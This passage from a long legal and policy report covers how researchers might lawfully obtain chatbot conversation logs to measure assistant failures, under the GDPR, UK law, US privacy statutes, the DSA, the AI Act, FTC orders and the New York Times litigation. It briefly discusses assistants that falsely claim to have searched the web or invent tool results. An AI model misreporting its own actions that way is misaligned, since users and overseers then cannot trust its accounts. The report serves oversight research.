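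Users keep some control when the legal basis is legitimate interests. They can object on grounds relating to their own situation, but the controllers can refuse if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest. They can also ask for erasure, which a researcher may refuse only if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one conversation from 50,000 would do neither, so the partners would have to comply. They therefore need a way to find a given user's conversations at least until the analysis begins, for instance through the random account codes described earlier.

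### Health data and other special categories

Many log studies could fail to comply with Article 9 of the GDPR, which prohibits the use of special categories of data, including health, sex life, religion and political opinions, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. A legal basis such as legitimate interests does not lift the prohibition. The categories also include what someone could infer from a text, so a user who asks about the side effects of an HIV drug has probably disclosed health data without naming an illness.

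This affects case (a) as well, because a random sample of 50,000 chats will include mentions of depression, pregnancies and arguments about elections, whatever the study is about. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) cite a Court of Justice ruling that if a dataset mixes special and ordinary data and the controller can't process them separately, it must treat the whole set as special.

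Three exceptions could matter here. The first is explicit consent. The second covers data that a person has manifestly made public, which excludes private chats. The third is an EU or national law that permits research with such data under suitable safeguards. The EDPB lists such provisions in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, among others, but notes that it has not reviewed them.

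The answer may therefore depend on which country's law applies. Most US AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 permits research with special categories of data if safeguards are in place, but separate regulations normally require explicit consent for health research, and a national committee must approve any exception. Case (b) may count as health research because clinicians will judge the model's answers by what those answers might do to people at risk of suicide. The partners could argue that they are only studying software, but they should put the question to the committee before they run the pilot.

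### De-identified data after EDPS v SRB

The GDPR would not apply if the data were anonymous, but removing names isn't enough to make it anonymous. An important judgment in September 2025 addressed what more is needed and from whose point of view anonymity should be assessed.

After Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which had no access to the key linking codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments. A lower court annulled that decision, but the Court of Justice set the lower court's judgment aside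 (CJEU press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. It also accepted that coded data can stop being personal for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But the duty to inform people depends on the collecting party's position at the time of collection. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) concludes that the controller disclosing the data stays bound by EU law whether or not the data are personal for the recipient.

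If the developer removes the names from 50,000 conversations, replaces account numbers with codes and gives the file to the university, the conversations are still personal data for the developer. It has to tell users that it is sharing them with the university. The conversations might be anonymous for the university, but the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation set conditions for this that are difficult to meet.

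To treat the conversations as anonymous, an evaluator must first be independent of the developer. In one EDPB example, a hospital sends coded patient records to a research institute, which decides on its own what to study and never returns the data. The authorities would judge anonymity from the institute's position. In another, a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on the retailer's behalf. The authorities would judge anonymity from the retailer's position, so the records are personal data for the agency too. An evaluator that works as the developer's processor can therefore never treat the conversations as anonymous. The invented study can't rely much on the institute example either, because its partners design the work together and would want to send wrongly graded conversations back to the developer.

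The chance of identifying someone must also be insignificant in practice. The EDPB expects controllers to consider dishonest employees, hackers, journalists, and the user's own friends and family. It warns against relying on the argument that nobody would want to identify the users. A contract that forbids identification can support technical protection, but it carries less weight than a legal ban. If the university is likely to pass the file to someone who could recognise the users, the data are personal for both the university and the recipient.

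Chats do badly on the EDPB's three technical criteria:

- **No Record Isolation.** No combination of details may be unique to one person. Almost every long conversation is unique.
- **No Linkage.** Nobody should be able to connect a record with information about the same person elsewhere. A user may have pasted in a cover letter that is also on a jobs website.
- **No Inference.** The data must not allow a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual that goes beyond general knowledge.

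Data that fail one of these criteria are not automatically personal, but the controller then has to examine whether anyone could realistically single people out. If some people in a dataset remain identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the controller handles the identifiable part separately. If the software that removes names fails on one conversation in a thousand, a file of 50,000 conversations will contain about 50 with names left in.

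Grouped results are much safer but not exempt. Suppose the partners publish that 412 users in the sample mentioned suicide, one user withdraws, and they publish a corrected figure of 411. Anyone who knows who withdrew now knows something about that person's health. The EDPB recommends testing for this by producing the result with and without one person's data and checking whether the comparison reveals anything about them. Technical ways to prevent such disclosures belong with the design of protected access.

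The EDPB says controllers should not tell users that data are "de-identified" or "anonymous" if people remain identifiable. The partners' privacy notice for EU users should instead use plain wording such as "we replace your name with a code".

### The pending reform

The anonymisation guidelines are still a draft. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the end of the consultation, and the law firm Lewis Silkin still described the guidelines as a draft on 10 November.

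The underlying law may change too. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital rules that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would have added a relative definition of personal data to the GDPR. Under that definition, according to Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), information would be personal only if its current holder could identify the person. The member states' governments kept the existing definition in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and added an Article 25a on when coded data count as personal. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes this as a restatement of EDPS v SRB.

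The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports a more critical view from the privacy group noyb, which says that user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data are personal. Both accounts can be true, because the definition of personal data would stay the same while the new article could change how often the data a recipient holds fall outside it.

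Three other proposed changes could affect a log study. According to noyb, Article 88bis of the Council's text would give companies that use or train AI a presumption that their legitimate interest prevails. That presumption might well cover using a grader to label conversations. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* also describes an exception that would allow sensitive data in developing and operating AI systems, with added safeguards, and a common definition of scientific research. None of these changes is law, so a study that starts now has to satisfy the present rules. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), dated 24 November, negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position.

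### Impact assessments and transfers abroad

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and the measures to reduce those risks, before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. Large-scale use of special categories always requires one. Case (b) certainly does, because it would mean searching about 2.4 million conversations for mentions of suicide. Case (a) probably does too, because of what a random sample contains. If a high risk remains that the partners can't reduce, they must consult the data protection authority before they start. The EDPB wants controllers to consider the relatives and friends of the people in the data as well, and harms such as stigma and damage to reputation.

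Sending personal data out of the EU requires a further ground, and letting a researcher in California open a file stored in Dublin counts as sending it. US companies can certify under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the Commission recognised in 2023. Only organisations under the authority of the US Federal Trade Commission or Department of Transportation can join, which excludes most universities and nonprofits. Those organisations normally sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses and assess whether US law undermines those clauses. In April 2026 the EDPB (2026) approved a certification seal as a tool for transfers, but a small evaluator is unlikely to obtain one for a single study. The simplest solution is to keep the evaluator inside the EU or give it only grouped results that meet the anonymity test.

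### Where UK law differs

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. The roles and legal bases are nearly the same as in the EU, but four differences help or protect a study like this one.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research as any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether public or private, commercial or not. This definition is easier to apply than a set of six indicators. The Act also lets researchers who reuse data collected directly from users skip individual notices if these would take disproportionate effort. The EU GDPR allows this only where the data came from someone other than the users.

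The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 also contains a research exception for special categories of data, so the partners don't have to look for a suitable national statute. The research must be in the public interest and must not be likely to cause substantial damage or distress. Except in approved medical research, its purpose must also not be to make decisions about particular people, so a plan to contact users in danger would need a separate ground.

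Finally, the 2018 Act makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the controller's consent, subject to some defences. A British evaluator is therefore barred from re-identifying users by statute as well as by contract. This strengthens the argument that the data are anonymous when the evaluator holds them, but not for conversations in which users give their own names.

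### Promises and state laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the main federal constraint on a developer is what it has told its users. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, and the FTC treats a broken privacy promise as deceptive. In 2023 it required the online counselling service BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for passing users' health information to advertisers after promising to keep it private. Breaking a privacy promise to run a safety study is still deceptive, even though the purpose is far better than advertising.

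The developer also can't simply rewrite its policy and apply the new version to old chats. In its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply a materially changed policy to information people had already provided. If the present policy doesn't allow access by outside researchers, the safer course is to change it, tell users clearly, and study only later conversations. This also largely meets the EU duty to inform.

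State laws add rules that vary considerably. California's privacy act does not treat de-identified information as personal if the business takes reasonable measures against re-identification, publicly commits not to attempt it, and binds recipients by contract. This is almost the reverse of the EDPB's position on contracts, and the same file could fall outside California's rules but be fully subject to the GDPR. Virginia exempts public or peer-reviewed research in the public interest if an institutional review board or a similar independent body oversees it. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers inferred information about mental health and generally requires separate consent before a company shares it. People can sue under the Washington act, so case (b) needs particular care with users in that state.

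### Whether the Stored Communications Act bars disclosure

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the federal statute most likely to stop a US developer from showing chats to outsiders. It bars two kinds of services offered to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of users' communications (18 U.S.C. § 2702). Electronic communication services let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services store or process data for customers. Congress had email and rented computers in mind, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot is either kind of service.

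There is a reasonable argument that the ban applies. Users send text to the developer's computers, which store and process it at the users' request, and this is close to the definition of a remote computing service. The Act has no exception for research. Removing names doesn't solve the problem, because "contents" includes any information about the substance or meaning of a communication.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that a chatbot user writes to the developer's system, not through it to another person. In Crowley v. CyberSource (2001), a federal court held that Amazon did not become a communication service by receiving messages from its customers. If the developer is the intended recipient, it can also consent to disclosure, since the Act accepts consent from either the sender or the intended recipient. The rule for remote computing services protects contents only if the provider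 may not access them for purposes other than storage and processing, but consumer terms usually let the developer use chats for research or training. A California appeals court relied on similar reasoning about Snap and Meta in 2024, but the state's Supreme Court then agreed to review the case, so a lawyer would check its current status.

For ordinary consumer chats, the argument that the ban does not apply seems stronger, but it depends on broad terms of use. The Act is more likely to apply where a developer has promised to use the data only to provide the service, as it often has with business customers. Caution is warranted because a person who wins a claim can recover at least $1,000, although some appeals courts require proof of actual harm. At that minimum, giving outsiders 150 conversations from 150 users would risk $150,000, and giving them all 50,000 would risk $50 million.

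The partners can avoid most of the risk by getting users' consent or by showing outsiders only counts. The developer can also reduce the risk by hiring outside readers as contractors who work inside its own systems, because it can then argue that it has not disclosed anything to a third party. However, this arrangement again raises the problem of whether the readers are independent of the developer.

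### What OpenAI and Anthropic have told users

The privacy policy that applies to a conversation is the one in force when it took place, so the partners should ask the developer for every version that covers their sample. The 2025 consumer privacy policies of OpenAI and Anthropic both listed research as a purpose for which the company could use personal data, and both allowed research with aggregated or de-identified information. These terms support a study by the developer's own staff, but neither policy set out a clear category for independent researchers who want to read conversations. Both allowed disclosure to service providers, a term that fits a contractor working under instructions better than a university with its own research questions.

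Anthropic has made more specific promises about Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. It says in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a help page online in late 2025, that it may share grouped results with outsiders or the public. It also promises that its employees get no access to raw conversations when Clio is used for research, and that the system never analyses a specific person's or customer's behaviour.

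That strong protection makes a misbehaviour rate hard to verify, because neither Anthropic's staff nor outsiders could read the flagged conversations in a research run. But Anthropic uses a different version of Clio to improve its safety systems, and a small number of authorised staff can trace that version's results to individual accounts. Who may check the grader therefore depends on whether a study counts as research or safety work. A study of how often the model misbehaves could be classed as either, so the developer should settle the classification with its lawyers and announce it before anyone opens a conversation. If the developer described the project as research in the press and as safety work in the access log, it would invite a complaint to the FTC.

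### Why business traffic is usually out of reach

When a bank buys an AI assistant for its staff, the bank normally remains the data controller and the developer acts as its processor. Standard contracts let the developer use the bank's content to provide the service, comply with the law and enforce its usage rules, but not to conduct a study with a university. Using the content for such a study would exceed the bank's instructions, which the GDPR treats as an infringement, and breach the contract.

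The bank also needs its own legal ground to approve the study, because its employees' chats may contain its customers' account details. Some of the developer's customers arrange for it to keep no records, or store the records in their own cloud accounts, so the developer may have nothing to share.

A practical alternative is to recruit one or two business customers as partners. A hospital, for example, has an interest in knowing how often its assistant invents a tool result, controls the data, and probably has its own ethics committee. The resulting rate would describe only that hospital, and the partners would have to make sure that the published result doesn't identify it without its agreement.

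### Minors and people who never used the assistant

The law gives children extra protection. The GDPR mentions them specifically in the balancing test for legitimate interests. Where a service relies on consent, a parent must give it for users under 16, though member states may lower that age to as low as 13. In the UK, the age is 13. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires verifiable parental consent before a service collects data from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or knows the user's age.

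In 2025 OpenAI accepted ChatGPT users from the age of 13, while Anthropic required Claude users to be adults. An age limit doesn't keep children out, so a grader will come across chats about homework and school bullying. The cautious approach is to exclude accounts that the developer knows or believes to belong to minors. In case (b) this would weaken the study, because teenagers who mention suicide are among the users of greatest concern. Including them would require a stronger justification in the impact assessment and the ethics application, and perhaps a separate study with parents' involvement.

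People mentioned in a chat have rights of their own. A user who asks about a suicidal sister may have disclosed the sister's health data, which the user's explicit consent does not cover. The controllers must tell the sister how they use her data, since they did not obtain it from her. The GDPR exempts them if informing her would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, which is nearly always the case when they have only a first name and a story. They must then protect her in other ways, such as publishing a notice about the study and removing details about people other than the user before anyone reads the text. This exemption does not permit the use of her health data under Article 9, so the partners still need a research law that covers her.

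### The tests applied to the two cases

Case (a) has a workable legal route. The study can rest on legitimate interests, and the partners can reduce the Article 9 problem by limiting what readers see. To check whether the assistant really searched the web, a reader needs the sentence claiming a search and the record of tool calls, but rarely the user's message about a divorce or a diagnosis. Software can remove the rest, and the developer can show the whole conversation only for the few flags that remain unclear. Far fewer people then see anything sensitive, but the software still processes special categories of data, so the developer needs a national research law or the UK exception for that step. If the developer's staff read the excerpts and the outsiders receive only counts, the Stored Communications Act is unlikely to matter. If the outsiders want to read the excerpts, the partners should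 first get written advice on the Act.

Case (b) can't be reduced in this way, because the search deliberately selects people by their mental health and a clinician has to read what the user wrote to judge an answer. In the EU, the partners need a full impact assessment and either explicit consent or a research law that plainly covers the study. In the United States, they have to deal with Washington's law and the Stored Communications Act, and check that the developer has never promised users that nobody would read such chats.

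The partners may find a sound legal basis in the UK and some EU countries but not in others. The study would then have to leave out users in those other countries, and the partners should state in its title and summary which countries it covers. Where there is no legal ground for using the stored chats, the partners can still ask people to share their conversations themselves.

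## Obtaining conversations from users, regulators and courts

The developer may decline to take part in a study, or its lawyers may conclude that it can't share its stored chats. The university and the nonprofit then need someone else who can hand over conversations or force the developer to do so. Users can share their own chats, regulators can demand information, and a judge can order a company to produce evidence.

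| Route | Who can use it | What it yields | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free chatbot run by researchers | Anyone who can pay for the model behind it | Conversations with that chatbot | About a year for WildChat's first million |
| Donated chat histories | Researchers with ethics approval and willing users | Long histories from a few dozen or a few hundred people | Up to a month per request, plus recruitment |
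| The EU's Digital Services Act | Researchers whom a regulator has vetted | Data on very large services that bear on a risk to society | From January 2027 for ChatGPT, then several months |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Information from the developer and access to the model | The Commission sets the deadline |
| Orders from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC | Written answers, and perhaps a public report | Nearly four years for a similar study of social media |
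| A lawsuit | A party whose claim makes the logs relevant | Logs for use in that case only | 20 months in the New York Times case |

### How WildChat obtained consent

Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations, by running chatbots themselves rather than relying on a developer's records. They offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and passed each message to OpenAI's API. Users didn't need an account, but they first had to accept an agreement on what data the team would collect, how it might use and share them, and how long it might keep them. They then had to consent separately to publication, in a second window, before they could start chatting.

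This is much stronger evidence of consent than a setting somewhere in an app. Making consent a condition of the service is easier to defend here, because the service existed to collect conversations and most users could have used ChatGPT instead. But about 30% of users had IP addresses in Russia, China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT, so they had less choice. The agreement was also broad, covering research, service improvement and product development. To satisfy the EDPB, a new European project should name the kind of research users are agreeing to.

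People who consented still revealed things they might later regret. The WildChat team had used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details in ten languages, and had replaced IP addresses with codes. But *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in the published conversations, and its researchers alerted the team. The team then removed more details, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), but it could not recall copies others had already downloaded.

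The free chatbots attracted an unusual group of users. Zhao and colleagues expected many to work in IT, and warned that anonymity might draw people who wanted to discuss topics they would avoid on a site with accounts. OpenAI's moderation tool classed 5.93% of turns as sexual and 0.05% as related to self-harm. *AI Fiction in the Wild* adds that some users may have had low incomes or lived where ChatGPT was banned, and that heavy users dominate the data. These claims about the users are plausible, but nobody can check them because the service asked users nothing about themselves.

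An open service also attracts automated traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed a later release, WildChat-4.8M, and found huge spikes in daily conversations and IP addresses towards the end of the collection period. One filter removed 677,000 conversations that came from only 3,099 coded IP addresses, and the study excluded all data from September 2024 onwards. It is also cautious about results for individual users, because an IP address does not reliably identify a person. A group that copies WildChat's method should plan for bots from the start. The misbehaviour rate it measures will still be that of its own chatbot, not the developer's product.

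### Donated chat histories

In a data donation, a user asks the developer for a copy of their chats with the real product and gives it to researchers. The Stored Communications Act does not prevent users from sharing their own chats, and the developer does not break any promise by giving users their own data.

Two GDPR rights help users in Europe obtain their conversations. Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) says the company has one month to reply. It can extend this by two months for complex requests. Article 20, the right to data portability, entitles people to a machine-readable file. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that this right covers only data that people provided themselves, and only where the company relies on consent or a contract. That excludes the assistant's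 answers, which a study of misbehaviour needs, so researchers should base the request on Article 15. Many assistants also have an export button that works for users outside Europe.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used the right of access to collect histories from 300 people. The team recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Participants followed instructions for requesting their data and uploaded the files to a website the team had built. The team explained the risks and obtained explicit consent. Participants had to donate their conversations but could withhold other kinds of data.

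The exported files contain more than the text of conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which uses the same donations, lists the time of each message, the model that answered and the user's ratings of answers. It also traced when ChatGPT used its memory tool to save a fact about the user, and which message prompted it. The files therefore record at least some tool calls, which case (a) depends on. If they record web searches as reliably, outsiders could check without the developer's help whether the assistant really searched. The partners should test this on a few of their own exports before recruiting anyone, and repeat the test for each assistant. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) found that nearly all the major online services it examined handled data access requests smoothly, but the amount of data they returned varied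 greatly.

A few hundred donors can supply enough conversations for a common failure. If 300 people each give 100 conversations, the partners have 30,000. At GPT-5.4's rate of 206.8 per 100,000 answers, and counting one answer per conversation, about 62 of them would misstate or invent a tool result. That would give a margin of error of about 25% if the conversations were independent, but each donor's chats resemble one another. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

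design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of conversations per person and *ρ* is the correlation between two conversations from the same person. Even if *ρ* is only 0.01, 100 conversations per person give a design effect of 1.99. The 30,000 conversations then carry about as much information as 15,000 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 35%. With 3,000 donors and ten conversations from each, the design effect falls to 1.09. It is therefore better to have more donors with fewer conversations each. This also exposes less of each person's life, but recruitment costs more.

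The partners would learn almost nothing about case (b) from the same 30,000 conversations. If the earlier plan's guesses are right, 60 of them would mention suicide, and the partners could expect one bad answer among those.

### Logs from people who report harm

To study rare and serious failures, researchers can recruit people who believe a chatbot has harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) did this with a survey approved by an ethics committee and shared through social media, public announcements and word of mouth. It also received logs through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The final sample had 19 participants.

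Logs like these show how a conversation goes wrong over weeks, which replaying single answers can't show. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that general collections of chat logs miss the long conversations and emotional dynamics of vulnerable users. But the 19 cases can't yield a misbehaviour rate, and a larger sample recruited the same way couldn't either, because everyone in the sample had already reported harm and the team excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The team also excluded logs in languages other than English and files that were hard to process, so the patterns may not hold for other users.

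Written accounts are easier to collect than logs. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathered 185 reports, some from users and some from people who knew them, and judged that 102 involved delusions. Only 86 reports gave the month the harm began. Such reports can reveal harms nobody was looking for, and relatives can describe what happened after the user closed the app. They can't establish what the chatbot wrote, because they rely on people's memories. Outsiders would also find the coding hard to check, since the study keeps the original texts private and considers requests only for the coded data.

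### The bias that volunteering brings

People who donate conversations differ from people who don't, possibly in ways related to the failure under study. If 1% of users have had a harmful conversation and those users are five times as likely to donate as everyone else, they will make up 4.8% of donors, nearly five times their share of all users.

The error can also go the other way. Someone who is ashamed of a conversation about suicide may delete it or stay out of the study, and exports probably omit temporary chats. A paid sample from Prolific has a different bias, since it consists of people who take online surveys, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* also required participants to have a long record of use. In that study, 71% of participants reported using ChatGPT for learning and education, which may reflect who took part as much as how people generally use ChatGPT.

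Researchers can partly correct for differences between donors and other users by weighting the donors to match the age, sex and country of all users. Weighting corrects only for differences they have measured, and few developers publish a detailed profile of their users. It is more useful to ask people who decline to donate why they declined, and whether they have ever had a conversation of the kind under study. Donors should also be able to remove individual chats before they upload the file, provided the software counts the removals. If donors remove 5% of their chats and the failure occurs in 0.2% of the rest, researchers know that the removed chats could greatly change the estimated failure rate.

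Donation also leaves open what to do about the health data of people mentioned in the chats, such as the user's suicidal sister.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Its notice, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives the services four months to comply, so the extra duties apply from January 2027. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot with this status and that OpenAI reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of its search function. The assistant in the invented study has only a few million users, so its developer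 does not have these duties.

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two kinds of access to data. Article 40(12) covers data that are publicly accessible on the service, which excludes private conversations. Nonprofits can use it without vetting. Article 40(4) can cover data that aren't public, but the researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The research must also help to detect or understand systemic risks in the EU, or assess what the company does about them.

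An application to study ChatGPT would go to Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator that supervises OpenAI under the DSA with the Commission. The 2025 rules on data access give the regulator up to 80 working days, about four months, to decide whether to send OpenAI a formal request. OpenAI then has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if access would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Any such request must propose an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide. Researchers who apply in January 2027 are unlikely to get data before the summer.

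It is unclear whether ChatGPT's designation under the DSA covers ordinary chats. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission as calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the chat function does not necessarily search the web, and that an earlier designation of Snapchat covered its social network but not its messaging. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. The Commission says it can investigate related systems where applicable, which supports their argument but does not settle what researchers may request.

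This uncertainty affects the two cases differently. A false claim to have searched the web, as in case (a), concerns the search function directly, but researchers would have to show that it contributes to a systemic risk, for instance by misleading people about an election or a disease. Case (b) fits a risk listed in the DSA, serious harm to mental well-being, but many of the conversations will have involved no search. In a first application, researchers would probably do best to request counts or a small sample of conversations in which the assistant did search. The request can oblige OpenAI to disclose data, but the researchers still need their own legal grounds under the GDPR.

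Vetted access works for AI products. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using it to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, take readers away from news sites. It is still unknown whether vetted access will give researchers private chatbot conversations.

### What the Commission can demand under the AI Act

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, including those behind the major assistants. Two of its powers could be relevant to a study of user conversations.

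Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess whether they comply. The article doesn't mention user conversations, but its wording is broad enough to cover a misbehaviour rate that the developer has already measured. The Commission could argue that it also covers a sample of chats, but it would have to show that it couldn't assess compliance without them, and the EU's data protection rules would still apply.

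Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when the information it has received is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model through the API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. This access does not extend to users' chats, but an expert with donated conversations could use it to run a replay study on a model that the developer would not otherwise have shared.

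A university can't use either power. It can send evidence to the Commission or to the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts that can alert the Commission to a risk and ask it to request information. The Commission can fine developers that refuse to comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the public may learn only that an investigation took place.

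### FTC orders and audit laws

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC require companies to answer questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power on seven companies with chatbots that can act as companions, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies. It asked how they test and monitor their products for harm, especially to children and teenagers, and how they use or share personal information from conversations.

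The questions are close to case (b), but the answers go to the FTC. It may publish a report, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial information. The FTC sent comparable orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published the staff report in September 2024. A similar delay would be a serious problem for evidence on chatbots, because the developers would have replaced their models several times by then.

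Audit laws are another possible route to conversations, and the DSA is the clearest example. It requires designated services to pay for a yearly independent audit and to give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. An auditor of ChatGPT could therefore argue for access to conversations that bear on OpenAI's duties. But the auditor works under a contract with OpenAI, checks compliance with the DSA and can't use the data for its own research.

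American state laws and bills offer less access to conversations. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't give outside auditors a right to see user conversations. The 2025 versions of California's AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct, but wouldn't require developers to give them access. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would let developers seek certification from private bodies, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits. A certifying body could require access to conversations, but a developer that objected could choose not to apply.

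Legislators often amend such bills, so an evaluator should check the current text of each, including Illinois's SB 315, to see whether it lists user conversations among the records that a developer must make available. A duty to allow an audit of a safety plan does not by itself include access to conversations. The federal Stored Communications Act would override even an explicit right of access if that Act covers chatbots.

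### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their models, and other news organisations joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT logs to show that the assistant reproduced their work. OpenAI (2025) describes in a court filing how the two sides agreed on a sample. The plaintiffs asked in May 2024 for logs related to their content. OpenAI replied that it compresses old conversations and stores them offline, where it can search only a little metadata, such as the date. It said it would have to unpack billions of chats to find every mention of the newspaper. The plaintiffs proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations and later asked the court for 120 million, but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

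The dispute then turned to whether the plaintiffs could have the whole sample. OpenAI wanted to run search terms and hand over only the matches. The plaintiffs themselves estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. OpenAI argued that handing over the rest would expose private matters, such as finances or immigration status, of millions of people unconnected to the case.

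Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with the plaintiffs in her *Order* of 7 November 2025. She relied on two safeguards: OpenAI was removing identifying details from all 20 million conversations, and a protective order already restricted what the parties could do with evidence. She also cited a music publishers' case in California, in which a court had ordered Anthropic to hand over a whole sample of five million records.

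ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. OpenAI had relied on an earlier ruling that protected wiretapped conversations. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Stein answered that ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily, whereas the people on the wiretaps had not known they were being recorded. He also accepted that logs without any copied articles could matter, because they might support OpenAI's fair use defence. Logs without failures matter for a similar reason when estimating a misbehaviour rate, because a search that returns only failures can't show how rare they are.

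The privacy objection is stronger than the rulings suggest. Wang's order calls the logs both "anonymized" and "de-identified", but many would remain personal data under the EDPB's criteria. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* criticises the judge for relying on anonymisation. The protective order reduces the danger because the court would punish a lawyer who leaked a chat, but it can't stop a reader from recognising someone.

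OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) records an order to give the same 20 million conversations to the plaintiffs in a related class action. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as recently discovered and reports that the parties would discuss privacy protections in a confidential meeting. Users therefore could not follow how the parties would protect their chats.

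In July 2026 the news organisations accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI misrepresented for two years how well it could search its logs and training data. They also allege that OpenAI made the data it handed over unfit for analysis, according to Darth Sahara's *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI calls the allegations false and says it limits access in order to protect its users.

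In August OpenAI opposed sanctions that could bar it from relying on the 20-million-chat sample (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). By early November the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The dispute over searching matters to any partner in a log study because outsiders can't easily test a developer's claim that something is technically impossible. The contract should therefore let the evaluator's engineer examine the storage system.

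### Why litigants' access does not serve researchers

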